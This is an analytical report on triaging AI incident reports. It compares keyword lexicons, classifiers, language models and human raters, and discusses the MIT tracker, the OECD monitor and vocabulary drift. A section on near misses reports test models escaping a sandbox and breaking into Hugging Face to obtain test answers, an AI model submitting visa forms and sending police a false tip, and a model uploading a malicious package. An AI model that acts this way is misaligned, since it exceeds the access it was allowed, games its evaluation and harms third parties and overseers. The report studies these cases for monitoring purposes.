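Lawyers preparing for a trial need nearly every document that bears on a question, and a word search may be the only practical way to find them. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well such searches worked on almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) from a large corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers and paralegals could revise each search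 as often as they liked, and it ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

To check, Blair and Maron drew random samples of documents that the searches had not retrieved, from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own results. Across the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. True recall was at most 20%, because nobody sampled the rest of the collection for other relevant documents.

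The lawyers were astonished because four out of five documents in their search results were relevant, and they couldn't tell from those results how many relevant documents the search had missed. An office that judged its lexicon by the reports at the top of the queue could make the same mistake.

The missed documents used other words. In one request, the lawyers wanted everything about one accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. Critics did call it an accident, but people who had been involved, and who might have been to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. Other documents discussed only the technical causes and mentioned neither the accident nor the people.

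Technical terms varied just as much. Documents about "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and, in the city that had tested it, the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these terms and stopped because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three search terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 other words and phrases that retrieved further relevant documents. Slang also caused trouble, such as when writers called a broken mechanism "dead".

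A lexicon would avoid one cause of the low recall. The searchers often required several words to appear together, to keep the results to a readable number, and every added word excluded some relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's example, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one word, and 70% of relevant documents contain it, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a second word, the figures are 50% and 60%, which gives 0.30. If the chances are independent, a search requiring both words finds 0.42 × 0.30, or about 13% of the relevant documents, while a lexicon that flags reports containing either word would find 1 − (0.58 × 0.70), or about 59%.

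Broader keyword searches return many more documents to read. In the lawsuit, many single-word searches each retrieved over 10,000 documents, a quarter of the collection. A weighted score reduces this problem by ranking the matches, but it can't rank a document that contains none of the words.

One objection is that the paralegals simply chose poor search terms. Blair and Maron reply that this is like selling someone a combination lock and leaving them to discover the combination. They also asked a lawyer to repeat five of the searches in person. The lawyer's average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Poor word choice is more of a problem for a one-off search than for a lexicon, because an incident office uses the same list every day and could spend weeks looking for missing words. But the list would still need to include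 the words that strangers would use to describe events nobody had yet seen.

The study is four decades old and concerns one lawsuit, so the 20% figure should not be applied to AI incidents. The explanation for it is still relevant, because people still use words like "difficulty" to describe an accident.

### Language models on the same kinds of report

A language model can recognise an "unfortunate situation" as an accident if the surrounding text makes that clear. Researchers have begun to give such models safety reports, though not always for triage. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models the narratives of 19 published radiation treatment incidents and asked each for root causes, lessons and suggested actions. These tasks come after triage, when someone has already decided that an incident deserves attention,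 so the study cannot show whether the models would have picked out those incidents from a queue of thousands.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) is closer to triage, but it used chatbot conversations rather than incident reports. Clinicians agreed that 106 of the ratings should be "high potential for harm", and language models gave that rating in 77% to 85% of those cases. The hospital word classifier had similar recall for extreme-risk reports, at 83% to 84%. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because the texts and definitions of harm differed. A fair comparison would test a current language model and a word classifier on the same incident reports.

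### Which conditions AI incident reports meet

Word searches worked best when they looked for one specific outcome. Restricting the reports to mistaken patient identity raised precision from 0.88 to 0.99, and the smoke words for safety defects transferred to a new brand better than those for defects in general. Deaths in AI incidents are specific enough for this kind of search, and some physical injuries may be. Severity as a whole is too broad, because it also covers wrongful arrests, privacy breaches, lost benefits and discrimination. Like the incidents in the hospitals' high-risk grade, many of these harms are serious and varied, and lack distinctive words. The hospital classifier missed between 57% and 84% of the reports in that grade.

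Wording also has to be reasonably standard. Hospital staff share a professional vocabulary, yet the research review *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) identifies the lack of codified terms as a main obstacle to analysing their reports. Moving the Australian classifier to another hospital's reporting system cut its recall for high-risk incidents from 43% to 16%. AI incident reports vary far more in source, style and language. The OECD monitor's summaries may be an exception, because language models write all of them to a common format. A lexicon might work better on those summaries than on the original articles, if the summaries keep the facts that matter.

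AIID has no severity field, so there are not yet any labelled examples from which to learn which words indicate severity. Creating them would not take very much work. Abrahams and colleagues needed 30 person-days to label 4,500 threads. At that pace, one person could label the roughly 1,700 entries in AIID in about 11 working days. Severity ratings would take longer because raters would have to compare many types of harm. A second rater would double the person-days.

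Finding enough grave cases would be harder. The hospital study used 290 examples of each grade. AIID is very unlikely to have 290 grave examples for each of the MIT tracker's 13 categories of harm, and it may have only a handful for the rarer categories. Words learned from so few examples would reflect a few famous cases, and the name of one company or victim might be mistaken for a sign of severity. A list of death and injury terms needs fewer examples, because people can write most of it themselves and use the labelled reports to check it.

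Human review is the easiest condition to meet. AIID's editors already read what they publish, and a regulator would presumably read a report before acting on it. Review makes low precision tolerable. In the search for misfiled deaths, three of every four matches were false alarms, but readers could discard them. Reviewers can't catch reports that the search missed, however. The lawyers reviewed every document they received and still thought they had found nearly four times the share of relevant documents that they actually had.

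The lawsuit also suggests that a word search works best when the person describing an event has no reason to play it down. Journalists and injured users usually have no such reason, but a company reporting on its own AI system may. Required fields for deaths, injuries and the number of people affected would make it harder to hide harm with bland wording, although the FDA's experience shows that reporters can fill in such fields wrongly too.

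## How well do people and language models rate severity?

A company may understate the severity of its own incident, and even people with nothing to gain disagree about how much harm an AI system caused. This disagreement limits how well human ratings can be used to test lexicons or language models. Language models produce the severity ratings in both the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the OECD monitor.

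### What human coders find hard

Before coders can rate an AI incident, they have to decide what the AI system caused. That means judging whether the harm would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. One coder may record a death, while another records only conversations that failed to help him. Paeth and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report incidents, because logs may be incomplete or destroyed.

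The extent of a harm is hard to judge when it is spread thinly over many people. In one AIID entry, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed content about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. The editors can't tell whether any single viewer was harmed, but they see a danger to society. Similarly, coders often can't tell whether an intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly, happened or only might have.

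CSET revised the definitions, examples and procedures in its harm scheme several times to make coders more consistent. According to Paeth and colleagues, the revisions reduced disagreement between coders but did not eliminate it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences.

In a second AIID scheme, which classifies the technical causes of incidents, coders mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and save the passage that supports it. Severity raters could use the same markers. In the chatbot example, "potentially fatal" would give a triage officer more information than a compromise rating of "moderate".

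### Two experts and ten incidents

The tracker's team ran a small pilot study to measure how far experts disagree and published it in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the AIID reports on ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each of seven risk domains, such as misinformation, and one more from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the language models and used no outside information. They rated each incident's severity for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings.

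Weighted kappa between the two MIT reviewers was only 0.31. The team suggests that the reviewers' different experience, gaps in the reports and the need for judgement all lowered agreement. The students in the car-forum study reached 0.90, but the MIT reviewers were rating a much broader concept and had not yet discussed the cases. Better instructions and more practice might raise their agreement.

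A kappa of 0.31 would severely limit any test of a lexicon. If kappa is treated as the reliability of one expert's ratings, even a perfect severity score would correlate with those ratings at only about 0.56 (√0.31). Researchers would have to average ratings from about nine such experts to reach a reliability of 0.80, assuming the experts' errors were independent.

The figure of 0.31 is uncertain. Few incidents cause ten types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably "negligible", and kappa would then depend on the few that were not. If two reviewers each rated 85 items as level 1 and 15 as level 3, and agreed on six of the level 3 items, their ratings would match 82% of the time, but kappa would be 0.29. If they agreed on eight instead, matching ratings would rise only to 86%, but kappa would rise to 0.45.

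*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) gives a real example of this instability. Krippendorff's alpha between its human coders averaged 0.585 across categories but was negative for one category with very few positive cases. The study attributes the negative value to the shortage of positive cases rather than substantive disagreement.

The 100 ratings also came from only ten incidents, so they contain much less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. If the two reviewers understood one incident differently, they may have disagreed on several of its ten ratings.

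### Did the models match the experts?

The reviewers rated the incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus rating for each. The team compared eight language models' ratings with this consensus. On severity, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the human figure of 0.31 most clearly, and Claude Opus 4.6 also met it. The team concluded that language models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline".

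However, the human baseline measures agreement between two individuals, while the models' scores measure agreement with a consensus. A consensus of two people usually contains less error than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. A simple calculation gives a third expert of equal ability an expected score of about 0.38 if the consensus is the average of the two reviewers' ratings, and about 0.56 if discussion removed every error. A model that scored 0.35 would therefore beat the published baseline but do worse than a third expert.

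A fairer method is to treat the model as one more rater and compare it with each person separately. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, did this for a program that decides whether an AIID incident matches a precise question, such as whether a self-driving car caused injury or property damage. The program used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. These were the average kappas:

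| Decision | Between two people | Between model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Self-driving cars: was there a relevant harm? | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: was there a relevant harm? | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model did better than people on the full match, which also requires the right kind of AI system or user. But it did much worse than people at judging whether a relevant harm had occurred in the self-driving cases, and that judgment is closer to what triage needs. Only three people rated the self-driving cases and four rated the chatbot cases, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the exercise as a sanity check. One person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot matches, possibly because that person had seen its answers. Without that pair, the model's average agreement would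 still be about 0.75. The raters also recorded severity, but the published agreement figures cover only the matching decisions.

The MIT team adjusted its prompts on the same ten incidents it used to test them, but only for a separate task, assigning each incident to one of the EU AI Act's risk tiers. Before the adjustment, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than expected by chance. Opus 4.6 was used to examine the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications, and its own score then reached the human baseline. That score could be much lower on new incidents. The team did not change the severity instructions, so tuning can't explain the severity results. But it used the ten incidents to choose between models, and the best of eight on a small sample will usually look better than it is.

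Kappa also doesn't show how many of the most severe harms a model would catch. The raw percentage of identical ratings is even less informative. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 1,166 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents were rated 1 for direct financial harm and only ten were rated 5. A program that rated every incident 1 would match 78% of these ratings but find none of the serious cases.

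Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, as *MHSafeEval* (2026) shows. Two experts judged whether the counsellor's behaviour was harmful in each of 100 dialogues, and researchers compared their verdicts with a language model's severity ratings. Raw agreement was between 78% and 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *MHSafeEval* nonetheless describes the ratings as aligning well with expert judgement.

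People and models can also differ systematically over which kinds of error are worse. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) asked both to rate mistakes in descriptions of images. People's average rating for a wrong colour differed by about 20 points from their rating for the study's reference type of mistake, while GPT-4o's differed by only about 2. Mistakes in image descriptions are very different from AI incidents, and GPT-4o is an old model. But if people and a model differed similarly in how they weigh privacy and physical injury, the order of a triage queue would change, and a single kappa for all types of harm could hide the difference.

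The pilot also tested whether each model gave the same answer when it rated the same incident three times. Averaged over severity and the four other classification tasks, consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. Haiku was nonetheless one of the three models that agreed best with the experts on severity. High consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since a program that rated every incident as negligible would be perfectly consistent.

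The MIT team acknowledges that two reviewers and ten incidents are too few for precise estimates. It promised a larger study, which does not seem to have appeared, and said it would set aside human-reviewed incidents for checking later versions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, states that a systematic validation "has not yet been completed". The MIT AI Incident Tracker's page on harm severity repeats the claim that its ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. The pilot didn't cover the three types of harm the tracker has added to its original ten, including psychological harm, so their ratings have even less support.

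### Rating the facts without the commentary

Dramatic writing can make an incident look worse than it was, a problem that affects both lexicons and language models. The tracker addresses this by using two separate requests to a language model, as described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). In the first, the model reads the reports, summarises the incident and lists the reported harms by type. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only this structured list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings.

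A word like "horrifying" should therefore have less influence on the rating than it would on a sentiment lexicon's score. But the second step can't recover a fact that the first left out. If the first step records an injury but omits that it was permanent, the rating will probably be too low.

The program stores a short reason for each rating and a measure of confidence in the analysis, so a reviewer can look for the source of a mistake. In early spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-level scale. These errors were more common for types of harm whose rating depends on how a report is worded than for those with countable consequences. A few ratings were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent.

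Mylius gives the 20% as a rough figure and doesn't say how many of the ratings were too low. In triage, rating a report too low is usually a more serious error than rating it too high, because nobody may read the report. TIME reported that the tool's developers hoped it would help policymakers sort large numbers of reports, so whether the errors are too high or too low could matter in practice.

Giudici and colleagues have already used the tracker's ratings to build an index of AI harm. For each of ten types of harm, the index measures how unevenly incidents are distributed over the five severity levels, combining separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm scored highest, at 0.461, and malicious content lowest, at 0.359. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the highest-ranking types may deserve closer attention when policymakers set priorities.

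But the index is high whenever most incidents share the same level, even if that level is the lowest. If every incident were rated 1 for all three kinds of harm, the formula would give 0.462, almost exactly the result for environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* showed only one incident with direct environmental damage above "negligible" in an earlier version of the data. Environmental harm therefore seems to lead the ranking because the incidents caused so little of it.

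Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity. A policymaker who saw only the ranking could easily miss that warning. Any errors in the language model's ratings also carry over into the index.

### How the OECD monitor filters the news

The MIT tracker starts with incidents that AIID's editors have already accepted. The OECD monitor has to find incidents in the news before it can rate them. According to the OECD, it has used the following process since November 2024:

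1. Event Registry, a news service, groups articles about the same event and tags them with concepts. The monitor retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
2. GPT-4o mini, a small model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among them.
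4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, severity and other fields. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
5. The same model compares the event with similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to group them together.

Using a small model first saves money, but every filter can discard real incidents. If the tags, the small model and the large model each kept 90% of the real incidents that reached them, only about 73% would reach the third step. The monitor would never rate the severity of the other 27%.

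The majority rule in the third step could also hide severe outcomes. If two early articles describe a near miss and a later one reports that someone died, the event's label would be "hazard". The rule keeps one badly written article from deciding the label, but the article that reports the worst outcome may be the only one that is up to date.

The OECD gives no accuracy figures for this process, which it is also using to relabel older records. Vei and colleagues point out that the monitor's severity field describes the type of outcome rather than its level, so anyone ranking incidents has to decide how the types compare.

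Duplicates are another problem for triage. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. An office that ranked the original entries by severity could end up reviewing the same few cases repeatedly.

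### Three models and a vote

Some researchers try to reduce errors by taking a vote among several models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used this method on 6,639 incidents to check a well-known list of security risks. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every incident to one of 20 types of risk or marked it as out of scope, but they did not rate severity.

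The precision of the resulting labels ranged from 93% to 13%. It was highest for clearly defined types such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. It was lowest for attacks on embedding databases, which the models confused with training-data tampering. A vote can correct a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that all the models make because they misapply the same definition.

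One of the authors also labelled 1,200 incidents by hand. The reviewer chose a label before seeing the models' votes, then made a final decision after seeing them. The first label differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases and the final one in 46%, so the reviewer changed to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. The votes may have helped the reviewer notice something they had missed, or may have swayed them. With only one reviewer, it is impossible to know which. An office whose staff check a model's severity ratings would face the same uncertainty unless some staff rated the reports before seeing the model's answer.

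The 75% figure probably overstates the models' error rate on the full set of incidents, because the sample included many incidents on which the models disagreed. Only 342 of the 6,639 incidents came from AIAAIC, the source closest to ordinary AI incident reports. The rest were mostly technical notices about software flaws. Lambros and Wilson checked precision only on the technical notices, so their results provide little evidence of how well the models classified news reports of harm. They also report that 2,394 incidents received the out-of-scope label, which is inconsistent with their later statement that the original classifier never used it.

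### What each method costs and gets wrong

The alternatives to a lexicon have different strengths, and none of these studies compared all of them on the same incidents.

| Method | Main cost | Can others see the reason for a score? | Does it give the same result twice? | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Building and maintaining the list | Yes, word by word | Always | Misses unlisted wording and misreads words with several meanings |
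| Trained classifier | Hundreds of labelled reports for each grade | Partly, if the model is simple | Yes, until someone retrains it | Misses varied kinds of harm and may do worse on another organisation's reports |
| Language model | Computing for each report and human ratings for testing | It can write a reason, which may not be the real one | 69% to 94% of the time in the MIT pilot | Invents details, may use only part of the scale, and can mistake general statements for events |
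| Human coders | Staff time | Yes, they can explain and answer questions | Two experts had a kappa of 0.31 | Disagree about cause and intangible harm |

Staff time is the main argument against using people alone. At the pace of the car-forum students, an office would need about seven full-time readers to cover the OECD monitor's 1,000 news events a day, and rating severity would take longer. People can still rate a sample for testing and check the reports that another method ranks near the top.

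A trained classifier needs many labelled examples of grave harms, which are scarce for some types of AI incident. A language model can rate reports without them, but an office would still need some to check the model's ratings.

A language model can also understand wording that is not on any list, but its mistakes are harder to predict. In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, the program estimated that the self-harm problem described above had occurred in two chatbot conversations in 2024 and 10,014 to 110,025 in 2025. Most of the increase came from two entries, one of them about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A triage program that made the same mistake could rank a report of a company's statistics above a report of an individual death.

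You can trace a lexicon score to the exact words that produced it, but that doesn't establish whether those words described a harm. A language model can generate an explanation of its rating that refers to the harm itself, which readers can more easily check against the report. But the explanation may omit what actually influenced the rating, and the model may rate the same report differently the next time.

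A regulator can make a language model's ratings more repeatable by running each report several times and taking the median, at several times the cost. It can also run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, so that ratings don't change when a company updates its service. Two of the three models that did best on severity in the MIT pilot, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5, can be downloaded. A regulator could therefore get much of a lexicon's stability and keep a model's ability to read whole sentences.

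## Can keywords detect risk before anyone is harmed?

Severity ratings describe harm that has already happened, but an incident office also wants warning of harm to come. If it treats a high lexicon score as a sign of risk, it can confuse three things: the harm an event did, the harm it nearly did, and how often a type of AI use leads to harm.

Each of these causes a different problem for a word list. If someone was hurt, the report usually mentions it, but a list will miss it if the writer used words that aren't on the list. If no one was hurt, there may be no injury to describe. The rate of harm depends on how often people used a system without trouble, which incident reports rarely include.

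Some near-miss reports contain injury words, as when the Australian hospital staff described what could have happened. A list of casualty words can therefore overrate a near miss if the writer describes possible injuries, and give it a score of zero if the writer describes only what happened.

### Two events without casualties

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models escaped from an isolated test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

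A casualty lexicon, a list of words for death and injury, would have matched nothing in that account. A broader list of violent words might have flagged "attack" and "execution", but only because the post uses the technical phrases "attack vectors" and "remote code execution", which refer to ways of breaking into a computer. A sentiment lexicon would also have performed poorly, because the post contains "grateful" twice and repeatedly mentions "security" and "safety".

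Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in a week earlier, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Cyber Daily, a security news site, quotes from this disclosure, and the quoted passage is just as technical. It mentions "command-and-control" (the means an attacker uses to direct a hacking operation) and an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had predicted.

The second case became public in October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that, according to a State Department official, one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The official said that the department processed none of them and that its systems were never "compromised or hacked".

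The official's account contains no casualty words either, but the full article does, because it also reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times sentence that mentions both events. The model did not cause a homicide, so a casualty lexicon would have flagged these stories for the wrong reason. It would have missed a story about the visa applications alone.

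Both cases caused some harm, since Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion and the police received false information. But they matter mainly because similar behaviour could do much more damage elsewhere. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The visa case also prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

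Legal rules can miss such events too. California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of that law's categories require someone to have been harmed. OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

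The White House task force took a much broader approach, telling AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, with no minimum severity. Its statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, names no penalty for failing to disclose. If companies do comply, officials will receive more reports of cases like these two, and a casualty lexicon would put many of them at the bottom of the queue.

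### Risk words without a risk event

An office could add words such as "risk", "threat" and "vulnerable" to its list, but people often write about risk when nothing has happened. Companies' annual filings, for example, are supposed to warn investors about what might go wrong.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 American-listed companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many warnings were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. A keyword search is a reasonable way to find these passages, and the researchers released a tool for this, but the rise in mentions doesn't show how much more dangerous AI became.

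Suppose a keyword search finds that 430 of 1,000 companies mention AI risk, and ten of the 1,000 have had a serious AI incident. Even if all ten are among the 430, only 2.3% of the companies found will have had a serious incident. The search also wouldn't show which of the 430 to read about first.

The OECD monitor has a similar problem with hazards. OECD's *Anthropic launches Claude Gov for U.S. national security agencies* (2025) classifies a product launch as an AI hazard. The machine-written explanation contains the phrases "plausible risks of significant harm" and "critical harms", so a lexicon of risk words would score it highly, even though it also states that nobody had reported any harm. Replacing the lexicon with a language model would not necessarily help, because a language model assigned the hazard label. The problem comes partly from the definition of a hazard, since almost any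 AI product for intelligence agencies could plausibly lead to harm.

Harm words also appear in statements that no harm occurred. OECD's *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) describes the order as coming "despite no reported actual harm". This record may well deserve attention, but a list containing "harm" would flag it because of a phrase that means no harm was reported.

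### A rate needs a count of uses

The number of incident reports depends on three factors:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

A rise in reports could therefore mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues designed their monitoring framework to distinguish between these explanations, and their main example is about chatbots and self-harm.

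They first ask in how many conversations each year American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or behaviors, or fails to discourage them. They count the bad response itself as the harm, whether or not the user was later injured.

No source gives the answer directly, so they estimate it in steps. They calculate from ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic that weekly American chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Multiplying the two figures gives the exposure, meaning the number of relevant conversations. They then use OpenAI's own tests to estimate the share of bad responses as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

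| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | ×0.56 |
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | ×6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | ×9.6 |

Total harm rose while harm per use fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the sixfold increase in AIID entries or the nearly tenfold increase in OECD entries might conclude that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous. If the estimates are right, entries per bad response rose about 3.5-fold in the AIID (6 divided by 1.7) and almost sixfold in the OECD database. Greater press attention, lawsuits over earlier cases, or duplicate entries could explain much of this rise.

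Counting keywords would repeat the error, because a monthly total of the word "suicide" would rise with the number of reports even if the rate stayed the same or fell. The total would also include entries that describe no individual victim. Of the 12 AIID entries for 2025, three were about safety tests and three described the problem in general.

On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. The average for 2025 was about 77,000 a week, so harm must have peaked during the year and then fallen sharply, which the yearly totals don't show. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a rise and fall within a period as a steady change.

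These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's results to every chatbot company and because the tests used "challenging" conversations, in which bad responses may be more common than usual. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to about a factor of two. It gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell, a 10% probability that both were rising, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive.

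For some harms, even a rough rate can't be estimated. The same framework could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. The data therefore omits most of the near misses that could give early warning.

A report of one person's death would not normally include the figures needed for the chatbot estimate, such as user numbers and test results, so a human expert or a language model reading it could not work out the rate either. An office that wants to prioritize the fastest-growing dangers has to get usage data separately, then decide which types of report to put first.

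### Could a list of actions catch hazards?

A defender of lexicons could accept all this and propose a list of actions and capabilities instead. Such a list might detect a near miss because the AI system still did something, even if there were no victims. The table shows the results of testing a short list ("access", "credentials", "hacked", "unauthorized" and "unsanctioned") on the accounts described above and on OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which summarises other cases in which Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems during tests.

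| Account | Words for death or injury | Words on the action list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first post on Hugging Face | None | "access" about a dozen times, "credentials" once |
| State Department official on the visa forms, in Curi and colleagues | None | "hacked", in a denial |
| Task force statement, in Curi and colleagues | None, though "harm" and "harmed" appear | "unauthorized" |
| New York Times sentence, in Political Wire | "homicide" | "access" |
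| OECD summary of other break-ins | None | "unauthorized", "access" |

The action list does much better than the casualty list, with at least one match in every account. But there are only five accounts, and anyone who knows the cases can easily choose words that fit them. The official's account of the visa forms matches only because the official denies there was a hack. The model filled in and submitted a public form, and adding "submitted" to the list would flag a great many harmless stories.

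"Access" also causes false alarms. In OpenAI's post, at least four of the matches come from phrases such as "access controls" and "trusted access", which describe safeguards or benefits. In the OECD record of the government shutdown order, "access" refers to customers' use of the models. In an AI Incident Database entry about an earlier Anthropic test, the word appears in a statement that the model "did not access" its own weights. A rule for negation could fix only this last example.

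Detecting an action is also easier than judging how dangerous it was. When Anthropic reviewed its models' cybersecurity incidents, it was most concerned about one in which a model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public library of Python software. It was concerned that the model was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. An action list might give this incident the same score as one in which a model reached a real website and did little there.

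To test an action list fairly, researchers would have to fix the words now and run them on future reports, preferably about other companies' systems. The test set should include plenty of ordinary text that uses the same vocabulary, such as security notices, product launches and evaluations in which the model stayed within its limits. Experts who had not seen the scores would judge whether each system had exceeded its authority and how much harm a similar event could plausibly do. They would also need to read a random sample of the reports with no matches, because the list would miss a plainly worded case like the visa forms.

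Researchers could not validate a lexicon just by checking whether high-scoring reports led to disasters. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in. If those controls prevent a worse break-in, a lexicon that had correctly flagged the report of the first one would appear to have raised a false alarm.

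## What happens when the vocabulary of incidents changes?

An office that tests a lexicon on this year's reports will keep using it next year. By then, the reports may describe different systems in different words, and some of the people writing them may know which words are on the list. Drift is a change over time in words, sources or raters that alters what a score means. It is easy to miss because the list and the scoring program stay the same.

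The language of incident reports changes for four main reasons. Writers adopt new words, old words take on new meanings, news coverage shifts to other subjects, and people learn which words trigger a review.

### From "facial recognition" to "jailbreak"

The OECD records that VADER mostly scored as positive also show how fast vocabulary can change. In *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, Raghupathi and colleagues looked for the words that best distinguished records from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used log-odds ratios, which compare a word's odds of appearing in the two periods. A rare word that became 20 times as common scores about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), and a word whose use did not change scores 0.

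The distinctive words of the earlier period included "facial", "recognition", "self-driving", "police" and "surveillance". Those of the later period included "generative", "hallucination", "prompt" and "jailbreak". A list learned from the earlier records, in the way the car-forum researchers learned their smoke words, might have given weight to "police" and none to "jailbreak". It could still have flagged a chatbot case that contained "died", since everyday words for death and injury probably change more slowly than technical ones.

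Several of the later words were in use before ChatGPT. For example, a list that included "hallucination" as a psychiatric symptom would have started flagging reports about chatbots that invented legal citations.

An office could repeat this comparison every few months to find words to add, but the method is slow to pick up rare ones. Raghupathi and colleagues' main table of word frequencies includes only terms that appeared in at least ten records. With the same cut-off, an office would not see the name of a new kind of harm until it had appeared in ten reports.

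New words can also keep reports from reaching the queue. The OECD monitor would miss an event if the tagging software it relies on did not link a new product or technique to AI.

### When "Super Intelligence" means AI

A government can change the meaning of a phrase in a day. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order covers reports, websites and letters, and defines the new term as whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence.

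AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so someone compiling a list of alarming terms before the order could reasonably have included it. The same list would now flag a federal report about a minor problem, such as a faulty spam filter.

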